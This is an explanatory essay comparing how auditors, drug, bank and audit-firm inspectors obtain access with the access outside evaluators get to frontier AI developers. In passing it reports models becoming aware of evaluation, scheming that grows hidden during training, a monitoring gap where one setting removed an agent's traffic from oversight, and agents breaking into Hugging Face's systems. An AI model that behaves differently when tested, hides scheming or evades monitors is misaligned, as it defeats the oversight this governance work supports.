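# How Inspectors in Other Industries Get Access, and What That Suggests for Evaluating Frontier AI

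## What is an access regime, and what access do AI evaluators have today?

An inspector from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission may enter a nuclear power plant without notice. An outsider who tests a new AI model for dangerous abilities usually works remotely, sending the model questions through an online interface on dates and terms that the developer sets. Both are external inspectors, meaning government or private-sector outsiders whose job is to check a company using information the public cannot see. An access regime is the full set of terms on which an inspector gets access, and these two inspectors work under very different ones.

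Financial auditors, drug regulators, aviation certifiers, bank examiners and weapons inspectors have had settled access regimes for decades, but evaluators of frontier AI are still working out terms with developers, mostly one contract at a time. Here, an evaluator is an outside person or body that tests a frontier AI model or checks its developer's safety practices. A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, that builds the most capable general-purpose models. The terms of access matter because they limit the assurance an evaluator can offer, meaning how much confidence an inspector's conclusion gives to people who cannot check for themselves.

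### Audit, inspection, certification and supervision

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets a standard. A familiar example is the accounting firm that a listed company pays to check its books for the benefit of shareholders and lenders. Audits differ in how independent the auditor is. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, a survey of American audit systems, distinguish first-party audits (a company checks its own products), second-party audits (a customer or other contract partner checks them) and third-party audits (an ostensibly independent body checks them). They add that a consultant paid by the company may call the work a third-party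 audit, but that the payment makes it doubtful whether the work should count as external oversight.

Inspection, in the narrow sense, means officials visiting a site to check whether it follows the rules or matches the owner's declarations. Drug regulators inspect factories on behalf of patients. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites on behalf of its member states, which want to know that no member is diverting material to weapons.

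In certification, a certifier examines a product against a standard, normally before it is sold, and issues a certificate that the maker needs to market it. The certificate is meant for people who will use the product but cannot test it. The Federal Aviation Administration, a public agency, certifies American airliners. In the EU, notified bodies certify many medical devices. A notified body is a private organisation that a member state designates and that the manufacturer hires and pays.

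Supervision continues indefinitely, and bank examiners are the standard example. They work for the regulator and come back year after year, with wide rights to information and discretion over what to examine. The public sees little of what they write.

Writers on AI use these words loosely. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) puts evaluations, inspections and monitoring all under "audit". Brundage and colleagues are stricter, using "evaluation" for measuring what a model or an organisation is like and "verification" for confirming a particular claim, such as how much computing power a training run used. Their "frontier AI audit" requires deep access to non-public information. In January 2026 they judged that the practice did not yet exist, apart from a few early examples at the lowest of their four grades of assurance. An auditor at the highest grade could rule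 out serious deception by the company, which nobody can yet do for a frontier developer.

### The eight terms of access

| Term | What it settles | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | What obliges the company to let the inspector in | A federal statute empowers US bank examiners |
| Scope | What the inspector may see and ask about | The examiner of a US national bank may look into all the bank's affairs |
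| Timing | When the inspector comes, with how much warning and for how long | US drug inspectors may enter a factory at any reasonable hour |
| Presence | Whether the inspector works on site | The US nuclear regulator keeps resident inspectors at power plants |
| Confidentiality | Who may learn what the inspector learned | A US bank may not freely disclose its examiners' findings |
| Appointment and pay | Who picks the inspector and who pays | A shipowner pays the classification society that surveys the ship |
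| Sanctions | What a company risks if it refuses, stalls or lies | US law treats drugs from a factory that refuses inspection as adulterated, which bars their sale |
| Reporting | Who receives the findings, and in what form | A listed company publishes its auditor's opinion with its yearly accounts |

Others have divided the subject in similar ways. Raji and colleagues compare audit systems on five features: how the system picks its targets and sets the scope, the auditor's independence, the auditor's privileges, professional standards, and what has to happen after the audit. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, work through seven design questions for AI, including how evaluators gather information and who they can take a serious concern to. Each of these terms achieves little on its own. An evaluator with a right to see everything can make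 little use of it in three days, and an evaluator with a generous contract may still be unable to publish its most important finding.

### Ways into a model

For most inspectors "access" means doors, files and people. In AI it also means something more technical, which takes some explaining.

A large AI model consists mainly of its weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts to improve the model's outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so developers guard them closely. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights at intervals, and each copy is called a checkpoint. Evaluators typically reach a checkpoint through an application programming interface (API). Their software sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back, while the weights stay on those servers.

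Which checkpoint an evaluator gets matters because testing only the finished model would not show how its behavior changed during training. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model remarked on being under evaluation in 2% of cases early in one stretch of training and in over 20% by the end. They also describe how signs of scheming, where a model appears to follow instructions while covertly pursuing something else, can grow during training and then stop being visible once the model no longer writes out its reasoning.

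Black-box access lets testers send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access also lets them examine the model's internals, and grey-box access lies in between. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, shows that access can vary widely within each category. Some black-box testers may get only the public product. Others may get a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse requests, or permission to switch off the filters that screen questions and answers. These extras help testers distinguish a model that cannot do something dangerous from one that can but refuses.

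Grey-box access might add log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to choose each word or word fragment. Testers want them because they make rare answers easier to measure. Suppose a model gives one dangerous answer once in a thousand tries. A tester who asks a hundred times has a chance of under 10% of seeing it, and needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance. If the tester can write that answer down in advance, they can add up the log-probabilities of its words to get its probability directly. Log-probabilities can also reveal trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that someone who analyses them may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture.

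Testers with white-box access can read and alter a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. They can also use gradients, which show how small changes to the model would change its output. This lets them look for internal signs of dishonesty, or alter the activations to bring out behaviour that questions alone do not trigger. They can also retrain the model towards goals they choose, to see what it is capable of. The developer does not have to hand over the weights for any of this, since testers can work on its premises or through a specially built interface.

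Papers use these labels differently. Charnock and colleagues treat access to a model's chain of thought, its written-out reasoning, as an addition to black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues class it as grey-box. A developer who announces "grey-box access" therefore gives little information about what access evaluators have.

Information about the model matters as well. If a model fails to answer a dangerous question, an evaluator who has read its standing instructions can tell whether they forbade the answer. For one evaluation, OpenAI attested to METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results, which is limited disclosure but better than none. The terms black-box and white-box describe access only to a model, whereas a bank examiner inspects the bank as an institution. An examiner doing the same at a frontier developer would look at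 board minutes, records of computing use and incident reports, and would interview staff. Brundage and colleagues list all of these as things an auditor might need.

### The evaluator's position in 2026

Brundage and colleagues found that as of December 2025, most people who evaluated frontier models had the same access as any member of the public, and only a select few had earlier or greater access. Writing in September 2026, Charnock and colleagues say those few usually test checkpoints through an API. Until recently, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), that often meant testing the final checkpoint shortly before release. Apollo, itself an evaluator, objects that some of the worst risks arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally, and that many depend on the controls around the model. It also points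 to evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result.

The legal basis for access is normally a confidential contract, which the parties draft from scratch each time. Developers also promise outside evaluation in their published safety policies, but the promises are conditional. The condition is "as appropriate" in Anthropic's policy and "when available and feasible" in OpenAI's. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, similarly describes third-party assessments as something to use "where appropriate". Where access rests on a contract alone, a developer can decline to sign one without breaking any law.

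That is starting to change. Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models. The Act also gives the European Commission enforcement powers. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks. California's SB 53 is lighter. Companies design and disclose their own risk practices, and government bodies may check those disclosures, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026). A duty to have an evaluator still leaves most of the eight terms unsettled. The EU code requires "appropriate" access, and Charnock and colleagues wrote their taxonomy largely because the code does not define that in practical terms.

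The developer has more say than evaluators over the remaining terms. It decides whether to invite anyone, and evaluators depend on its goodwill for access and sometimes for money. It also sets the schedule. Evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. After release, companies frequently update their systems without inviting evaluators back. Developers also influence what is published. Brundage and colleagues found that the reports companies issue with new models often leave out the evaluators' methods, and sometimes their names. In September 2026 OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), these include giving the company time to fix problems before the assessor publishes.

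Much of this picture comes from people who evaluate models or want to, and who therefore have an interest in wider access. But the developers' own wording supports their main point, that outside testing is something a company grants. Companies have legitimate reasons to be careful about granting it. An evaluator who learns how to get round a safety filter knows something that would help an attacker, and one who works for several developers may unintentionally carry ideas from one to the next. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that such limits on sharing information are a reason to use evaluators. Because the company cannot publish everything that bears on safety, it gives outsiders deep access and has them share evidence and conclusions.

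A few contracts from the autumn of 2026 are more generous, and some provide for embedded assessments, in which evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually on site. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI is unusually public because it lets Apollo explain the limits of its own work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish anything it learned by talking to staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can tell readers so. These terms are much better than a confidential contract for a week of API access, but OpenAI can still block publication of any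 finding that rests only on what its employees said.

Evaluators want more access than that. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over a hundred signatories, asks for the access that a developer's highly privileged employees have, private conversations with staff, and funding that evaluators would not risk losing over an unflattering report. It would let companies redact only temporarily, and only to protect a short list of interests such as security and customers' data.

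### Who should do the inspecting

Several groups of researchers have looked to older industries for guidance, and they disagree about who should inspect. Raji and colleagues want a wide set of third parties, including academics, journalists and civil society groups, and they warn against leaving audits to employees and hired consultants. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes and would give the state the most sensitive work, the grey-box and white-box tests that bear on public safety. Private auditors would handle governance, security and black-box tests under public oversight. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors for nearly everything, with a public body to accredit and discipline them. Charnock and colleagues care more about getting independent evaluators inside the company than about who employs them, and they would bring in government when a serious concern goes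 unresolved. They name Wills (2025) among earlier writers who thought AI could learn from industries with on-site reviews.

Supporters of state evaluation value its independence, while critics doubt that governments have the capacity for it. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies are most involved where information is sensitive, claims are costly to verify, risks are uncertain and outsiders could be seriously harmed. They think all four conditions apply to advanced AI, and estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. Their study shows how regimes are arranged but does not measure which arrangements work. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments could hire and keep such staff or keep up with the industry, and they would rather not concentrate so much power over AI in one institution. They propose private auditing, and some of them work for organisations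 that would be natural candidates to do it.

Facial recognition offers at least one precedent for involving a wider circle of outsiders. The US standards agency NIST tested facial recognition software regularly for years without measuring how error rates differed between demographic groups. The issue got little attention until an outside audit, Gender Shades, and by 2019 the official figures showed that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. Outsiders could study those products without anyone's permission, but they can't do that with a frontier model that its developer uses only internally.

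## What may an inspector demand to see?

Financial auditors work under unusually detailed rules about what they can demand from a company and what they can still say if it refuses. An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's yearly accounts fairly represent its finances. The people who prepared the accounts also hold the evidence, so an auditor limited to what management offered could vouch for very little.

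### The British auditor's rights

Part 16 of the *Companies Act 2006* gives a British company's auditor a right of access "at all times" to its books, accounts and vouchers (the invoices, receipts and similar papers behind each entry). The auditor can also require information and explanations from any officer or employee, anyone else who holds the company's books, and people who have since left, about matters from their time there. They must provide whatever the auditor "thinks necessary" for the audit, so a finance director has little room to object that a request is irrelevant.

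The right extends to subsidiaries. If a subsidiary is a UK company, the auditor can question it, its staff and its own auditor directly. If the subsidiary is foreign, the auditor has to ask the parent company to obtain the answer, and the parent must take all steps reasonably open to it to do so.

Nobody has to reveal legally privileged material, such as confidential advice from a lawyer. If someone answers the auditor's questions, prosecutors cannot use the answers against them except in a case about misleading or delaying the auditor.

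Under Britain's *Companies Act 2006*, anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives an auditor materially false information risks up to two years in prison. Anyone who fails to answer without delay risks only a fine, and has a defence if answering was not reasonably practicable. The fine is currently £1,000 at most, which is too little to make a large company hand over a damaging file. The auditor can ask a court for an injunction, but the audit report is more useful. An auditor who did not get all the information they believed necessary must say so in the report, which goes to the shareholders. The Act's official explanatory notes describe these rules as a restatement of older law, so British companies have been subject to them for decades.

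### The American auditor's contract

American securities law gives auditors no matching right to inspect a company's records; their access starts with a contract. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of American listed companies. Under its *AS 1301* (2012), the auditor must record the terms of the audit in an engagement letter every year, and must decline the work if they cannot agree terms with the company's audit committee, the group of directors that oversees the audit. The letter makes management responsible for giving the auditor "all financial records and relevant information" (*Auditing Standard No. 16*, an earlier numbering of the same standard).

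Auditors rarely need to sue over a broken promise of this kind. A listed company must file audited accounts each year with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the auditor can withhold the opinion that makes the filing acceptable.

In the United States, as in Britain, lying to an auditor is illegal. The SEC's *Regulation 13b-2* forbids directors and officers to make materially false statements to an accountant or to leave out material facts. Congress asked for a broader ban in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, and the SEC's *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* (2003) introduced it. Officers, directors and people acting under their direction may not coerce, manipulate or mislead an auditor if they knew, or should have known, that this could make the accounts materially misleading. The ban can cover a customer or lender who sends the auditor a false confirmation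 at a director's request. The SEC accepted that handing over information slowly could also break the rule in some circumstances. But an officer who openly refuses to produce a document has not clearly misled anyone, and in that case the American system relies mostly on how the auditor responds.

### An auditor and a missing loan contract

Auditors use the term "scope limitation" for a restriction that stops them from getting the evidence they need. Sometimes nobody is to blame, as when a fire has destroyed the records. If management imposed the restriction, the auditor has to follow a set sequence of steps.

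A manufacturer has £200 million of assets and owes £60 million to one bank. The auditor asks for the loan contract, and the finance director refuses, saying it is confidential. Bank statements show that the money arrived, but not when the loan falls due, which assets the company has pledged, or what covenants it has accepted. Covenants are promises to the lender, such as keeping debt below a set multiple of earnings, and a company that breaks one may have to repay the whole loan at once.

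Britain and many other countries base their rules for this situation on the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*. The auditor first asks management to lift the restriction. If management won't, the auditor tells the board and looks for other evidence. Here the auditor could ask the bank to confirm the terms, read the minutes of the meeting that approved the loan, and search the public register of charges over British companies' assets. If that answers the question, the auditor can give a normal opinion, because a blocked procedure is not a scope limitation when another procedure provides the same evidence.

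Suppose the bank will confirm the balance and the repayment date but not the rest. The auditor must then judge how wrong the accounts could be. If the possible error is material (big enough to matter to readers) but confined to a modest part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, stating that the accounts are fair "except for the possible effects" of the missing evidence. A qualified opinion might be enough if the only thing left unconfirmed were which machines the company had pledged.

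Unknown covenants are more serious because the company may already have broken one, and may be unable to repay £60 million on demand. The IAASB calls a possible error pervasive if it spreads beyond particular items, could affect a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concerns a disclosure that is fundamental to understanding them. An auditor who faces a possible error that is both material and pervasive must withdraw from the audit if that is legal and practicable. Otherwise the auditor issues a disclaimer, a report that gives no opinion and explains why.

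In a disclaimer, the auditor must say they were "engaged to audit" the accounts, because they did not manage to audit them. They may not give a clean opinion on any part of the accounts, but they must still describe any other problems they know of that would have changed their opinion.

American auditors have less room for compromise. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3105* (2017), when a client imposes restrictions that significantly limit the audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion on the financial statements. The standard gives no reason at that point, but one possible reason is that a company probably knows what is in a contract it withholds, so the refusal may itself be a sign of a problem.

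### What a disclaimer costs

According to the SEC staff's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017), an American listed company does not meet the requirement for an audit opinion if its auditor's report contains a disclaimer. The staff also find that a company has not had the required audit if the opinion is qualified because of a scope limitation. Waivers are possible but rare. The annual report counts as late, and the company can lose the use of Form S-3, a short form for selling new securities quickly. Lateness also affects Form S-8, for issuing shares to employees, and Rule 144, which lets investors resell certain unregistered shares.

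The stock exchange may also step in. Compliance Week reported in May 2005 that Nasdaq was threatening to delist a company because its auditor had disclaimed an opinion. Several disclaimers from that period concerned internal controls rather than the accounts, and at least one was issued because the company had not finished its own assessment, so a disclaimer does not always mean that something is hidden.

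Faced with these consequences, most directors would produce the loan contract. The consequences also hurt shareholders, the people the audit is meant to protect, which gives them a reason to press the board. But an auditor paid by the company may accept weak evidence to avoid causing such harm, so the small number of disclaimers among listed companies does not prove that auditors get what they ask for. The rules also don't help an auditor who does not realise that anything is missing. Wirecard, a German payments company, gave its auditors false documents for €1.9 billion in cash that probably never existed.

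### Two public inspectors, two kinds of scope

Public inspectors get their powers from statute, and Congress has set very different limits for inspections of banks and drug factories. Section 481 of Title 12 of the US Code lets the examiner of a national bank thoroughly examine all the bank's affairs and question its officers and agents under oath. The section lists no forbidden subjects, and it also lets the examiner look into affiliated companies as far as necessary to reveal their relations with the bank.

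Under Section 704 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may enter a drug factory and examine the records, processes and controls that bear on whether its products break the law. They may not demand financial data, pricing data, sales data other than shipment records, or personnel data other than the qualifications of technical staff. They also may not demand research data, except for certain data on new drugs, devices and some other products that FDA rules already make subject to reporting or inspection. Congress wrote most of these exclusions in 1962, when it opened the records of prescription-drug factories to inspectors.

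The difference makes sense given what each inspector is looking for. A bank can fail because of bad loans, fraud or a broken computer system, and the examiner does not know beforehand which records will show the problem. A drug inspector mainly wants to know whether the factory makes its products properly, which has little to do with their price. The FDA also sees a great deal of research when a company applies to sell a new drug.

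A frontier developer is more like the bank in this respect. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see records of how a developer allocates its computing power, partly because gaps in them may point to an undisclosed training run. Much of that information might count as financial or research data, which an AI law that copied the FDA's exclusions would keep from inspectors. Still, a short written list of exclusions is useful because it stops a company from inventing new ones during an inspection.

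### Matching the conclusion to the access

Two proposals for AI borrow from the auditor's approach. One, from Brundage and colleagues, is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, in which what an auditor may conclude depends on what the auditor was able to see. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Access | Example of a conclusion | What could still escape | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks or months of black-box tests on several versions, with some internal documents | Tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
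| 2, moderate | Months of grey-box tests, computing records, samples of training logs, staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years of white-box access and authority to examine any system or decision | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
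| 4, very high | Continuous access, checks on the hardware, short-notice visits | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion methods unknown to the designers of the checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might be feasible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon.

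The scale makes it harder for a company to present three weeks of API testing as a verdict on its safety, but it could also hide a refusal. Suppose a developer refuses a request for training logs and then hires someone to do a level 1 audit, which does not need them. Readers see a favourable report and never learn about the refusal. In accounting, the PCAOB addresses this problem by allowing an auditor to report on a balance sheet alone, without treating it as a scope limitation, only if the auditor has unlimited access to the information behind the balance sheet. An AI auditor could apply the same condition at each level, and also publish what it asked for before the parties agreed on a level.

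If a company denies access during an audit without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the missing evidence would have counted against the company. They cite the two auditing standards on scope limitations as precedents, but accountants don't go that far. The IAASB reserves an adverse opinion for cases where auditors have evidence that the accounts are seriously wrong. When auditors lack the evidence to judge, they give a disclaimer. An adverse inference would deter refusals more strongly, but an evaluator who drew one wrongly would have accused a company of something it didn't do.

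### The access an employee would have

The other proposal, from Charnock and colleagues, would by default give evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work, such as the developer's own risk assessors or its senior alignment researchers (who study whether models pursue the goals their developers intend). Evaluators could ask for more, and the developer would have to provide it or give a specific reason for refusing.

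This means an evaluator no longer has to explain why it needs a document it has never seen, and a developer cannot easily call a system too sensitive for any assessor if its own assessors use it every day. An early trial suggests that such access is worth having. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing how the company monitors its internal AI agents. METR found that changing one setting made an agent's traffic appear to come from another source, which removed it from monitoring entirely. It reported that some of the weaknesses would have been "highly non-obvious" without technical knowledge of Anthropic's systems. A tester with only API access would have had little chance of finding them.

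A weakness of employee parity is that an evaluator's access depends on what the company already shows its employees, whereas a British auditor decides what the audit needs. If a developer gives its risk team a narrow view, evaluators start with the same narrow view. Parity also doesn't help when no employee keeps the relevant records, and METR found that developers vary in how thoroughly they track their internal use of computing power.

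How much an evaluator can see therefore depends heavily on which employee counts as comparable. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes internal auditors as staff who report to the board and are supposed to have unrestricted access to internal information. An evaluator with the same access as an internal auditor would see much more than one with the same access as a researcher on a single team.

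### A disclaimer from an AI evaluator

An AI evaluator could easily adapt the accountant's form. A hypothetical report might read: "We were engaged to assess whether the company's monitoring would catch an agent that tried to copy its own weights. Because the company did not let us test the live system and instead offered logs covering eleven days, we express no conclusion."

Evaluators have published parts of such a statement. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review, and gave much of the analysis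 to AI agents that were often unreliable. An accountant would ask how these limits affected each conclusion. For example, the transcripts may be good evidence of what the agents did in July but are weak evidence of how the model would behave under different restrictions.

Evaluators would find it harder than auditors do to choose between a qualified conclusion and a disclaimer. Auditors have long experience of deciding whether a possible error is material, and can often express it in money, but evaluators have no agreed way to judge how much an untested safeguard matters. Time is another difficulty. The PCAOB lists "an unreasonably brief time" to finish an audit as a possible scope limitation, and by that standard an evaluator given a week with a new model could often have grounds to qualify the report.

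The accountants' ban on partial comfort would change AI reports most. Evaluators often publish narrow statements that they found no sign of some danger, and readers may take these as reassurance about the whole model. An evaluator that followed the IAASB's rule would leave out such statements once it had disclaimed an opinion, but would still report every danger it had found. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators state whether the company's redactions are material to their conclusions, a milder rule that developers may find easier to accept. Similarly, Apollo Research has the right to tell readers if OpenAI has refused to attest to a finding.

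At present, a disclaimer might hurt the evaluator more than the developer. The developer could still release its model, and it need not invite the same evaluator again. The SEC rejects filings that come with a disclaimer, but no agency would do the same to an AI developer. Illinois's SB 315 requires a yearly audit, but not a clean opinion before a model is released. The public would learn that no outsider had been able to check the model, though they would still be exposed to any risks it posed.

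Customers could change that sooner than legislators could. Brundage and colleagues want governments to write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, with the strictest ones for health and defence. If a defence ministry bought only from developers with a favourable level 2 report, a developer that withheld its computing records from the auditor would risk losing the contract.

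## What happens when a company refuses or obstructs an inspector?

When a listed company withholds evidence from its auditor, the main threat it faces is action by the SEC and the stock exchange. Public inspectors can usually pressure a company themselves or ask a court to do so. Their options range from mild to severe, and most inspection laws combine several.

| Measure | How it works | Main weakness |
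|---|---|---|
| Consent as a licence condition | The company accepts inspections in return for permission to operate, and can lose the permission if it refuses | Useless where the business needs no licence |
| Statutory right of entry | A law gives the inspector access, whether or not the company agrees | The law may not allow force |
| Warrant | A judge authorises the inspector to enter and search | The agency must first persuade a judge |
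| Subpoena | An official order requires documents or testimony | The company searches its own files, and can contest the order |
| Fine | The company pays for refusing | A rich company may prefer to pay |
| Prosecution | A court can imprison the people responsible | Prosecutors need proof beyond reasonable doubt, often of intent |
| Loss of market | The company cannot sell its product or shares | Customers and investors suffer too |

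A right to enter does not always include a right to use force. In the *Colonnade* case of 1970, federal agents forced open a caterer's liquor storeroom after the owner refused to unlock it. The US Supreme Court ruled against the agents. Congress had made refusal an offence with a $500 fine, and the Court took this to mean that agents could not use force without a warrant.

### When an American inspector needs a warrant

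The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and it protects businesses as well as homes. In 1975 a workplace safety inspector came to inspect Barlow's, a plumbing and electrical firm in Idaho. The firm had come up in the agency's selection process, and nobody had complained about it. The owner asked for a warrant and, when the inspector had none, turned him away.

The Supreme Court sided with the owner in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), but it made the warrant easy to get. It held that the agency can get one without evidence of a violation if the inspection follows reasonable legislative or administrative standards, such as a neutral plan for choosing sites. The judge mainly makes sure that inspectors don't pick targets on a whim. The Court left open whether other inspection laws could allow inspections without a warrant, since their purposes and privacy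 safeguards differ.

It set out the test for such laws in *New York v. Burger* (1987). Five plain-clothes police officers had inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant, under a state law on businesses that take cars apart. The owner had neither the required licence nor the required record of his stock, and the officers found stolen vehicles. The Court upheld the search because the business was "closely regulated". People who enter such a trade know that officials will look over their shoulder, so they can expect less privacy. Even then, a warrantless inspection has to meet three conditions:

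- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the business.
- Warrantless inspections are necessary to make the regulation work.
- The law does the job of a warrant, by telling owners that inspections will happen and limiting their time, place and scope.

Justice Brennan objected in his dissent that if junkyards counted as closely regulated, almost every business would too. In 1992, New York's highest court rejected the exception under the state constitution. The Supreme Court has since read the category narrowly. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it said it had only ever placed four industries there: liquor, firearms, mining and car junkyards. It refused to add hotels, and it struck down a city rule that made hotel owners show their guest registers to police on demand, because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment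 for refusing.

A frontier developer could argue that its industry has almost no history of inspection. The government could answer that *Burger* accepted a fairly recent set of rules, and that *Patel* gave weight to whether a business poses a clear and significant risk to the public. Nobody can be sure which argument would win. A legislature could avoid most of the problem by letting inspectors apply for a *Barlow's* warrant whenever a developer refuses entry, which would add little more than some delay.

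### The drug factory that turns an inspector away

Refusing an authorised FDA inspection has long been a crime under American law, and a first offence can bring up to a year in prison. But the penalty requires a prosecution, and the manager of a foreign factory may never come before an American court.

Section 707 of the US Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act, signed on 9 July 2012, deems a drug adulterated if the owner or operator of the factory delays, denies or limits an inspection, or refuses to let the inspector in. "Adulterated" ordinarily describes a drug that is contaminated, below strength or made in poor conditions, but after a refusal the FDA can apply the term without showing that anything is wrong with the drug.

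If a foreign factory that makes tablets for the American market refuses to let an FDA inspector into its laboratory, the law treats the tablets as adulterated, even if nothing is wrong with them. The FDA has to prove only that the managers refused. Shipping the tablets into the United States is then illegal, and officials can stop them at the border, where the FDA may refuse any drug that merely appears to be adulterated. The factory loses its American sales until it lets an inspector in, and no one has to find the managers or put them on trial. Congress extended the rule to medical devices in 2017, according to an FDA notice.

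*Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device Inspection* (2024) explains what the FDA counts as delaying or limiting an inspection. Its examples include leaving an inspector in a conference room for an unreasonable time without the necessary documents, and sending staff home and then telling the inspector that the factory isn't making anything. A company can defend itself with a reasonable explanation, for example that the inspector had to put on protective clothing before entering a sterile room.

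The rule removes most of the reason for refusing, because a factory with something to hide would lose the American market just for shutting out the inspector. But a ban can also deprive patients of a medicine they need, and the FDA has sometimes let factories under import bans keep supplying drugs that were in short supply. A company that makes something irreplaceable therefore has some protection against the penalty. It is also hard to tell how many refusals the rule has prevented, since a factory that admits an inspector leaves no record of whether it considered refusing.

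A similar AI law could bar a developer that blocked an authorised evaluation of a model from releasing that model. The regulator would not have to show that the model was dangerous, which it might be unable to do without the evaluation. The law would put little pressure on a developer that wanted to use the model only internally.

### Obstructing a bank examiner

An executive may want to deceive an inspector even when the company would be better off cooperating. If examiners discover that a loan officer has hidden losses, the officer may lose their career, while shareholders pay any fine. Under Section 1517 of Title 18 of the US Code, anyone who corruptly obstructs, or tries to obstruct, a federal agency's examination of a financial institution therefore faces up to five years in prison.

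Because the offence requires acting "corruptly", prosecutors can use it against someone who shreds a file or invents an answer, but would struggle to use it against a bank that was merely slow or disorganised. They can also charge a bank itself with conspiring to obstruct its regulator. In 2018 the American subsidiary of Rabobank, a Dutch bank, pleaded guilty to such a conspiracy after concealing weaknesses in its controls against money laundering, and agreed to forfeit more than $360 million.

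These penalties apply only when someone finds out about the obstruction. They work best alongside a right to examine the bank's records, because a false answer is riskier when the examiner can check it.

### China and the American audit inspectors

American warrants and subpoenas cannot get an inspector into an office in Beijing. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for audit firms and inspects them, ran into this problem because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires foreign firms to submit to inspection if they audit companies listed in the United States. PCAOB inspectors review files from finished audits to check whether the auditors did enough work to support their opinions.

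For more than a decade, Chinese authorities blocked full inspections of audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing sovereignty and state secrets. A revised securities law that took effect in March 2020 forbade people in China to give foreign regulators documents on securities business without official permission, so audit firms could not comply with both Chinese authorities and foreign regulators.

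A month later Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that staff had apparently fabricated about $310 million of sales. The scandal added to the pressure for the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law on 18 December 2020. Under the Act, the SEC had to ban trading in a company's shares in the United States if a foreign government's position kept the PCAOB from fully inspecting the company's auditor for three years in a row. This threatened the auditor's clients, which had far more to lose than the auditor.

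On 16 December 2021 the PCAOB determined that it could not completely inspect audit firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. During 2022 the SEC named well over a hundred companies that used these firms. On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed a protocol with the Chinese authorities. The PCAOB said that it alone would choose which firms and audits to examine, and that its inspectors would see complete audit papers and could interview staff. China's securities regulator stressed that the papers would come through Chinese regulators, who would also take part in the interviews.

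More than thirty PCAOB staff spent about nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn testing the arrangement. On 15 December 2022 the board announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time, and withdrew its earlier determination. The inspectors had reviewed eight audits by KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong, and in seven they found deficiencies so serious that the auditors lacked sufficient evidence for their opinions.

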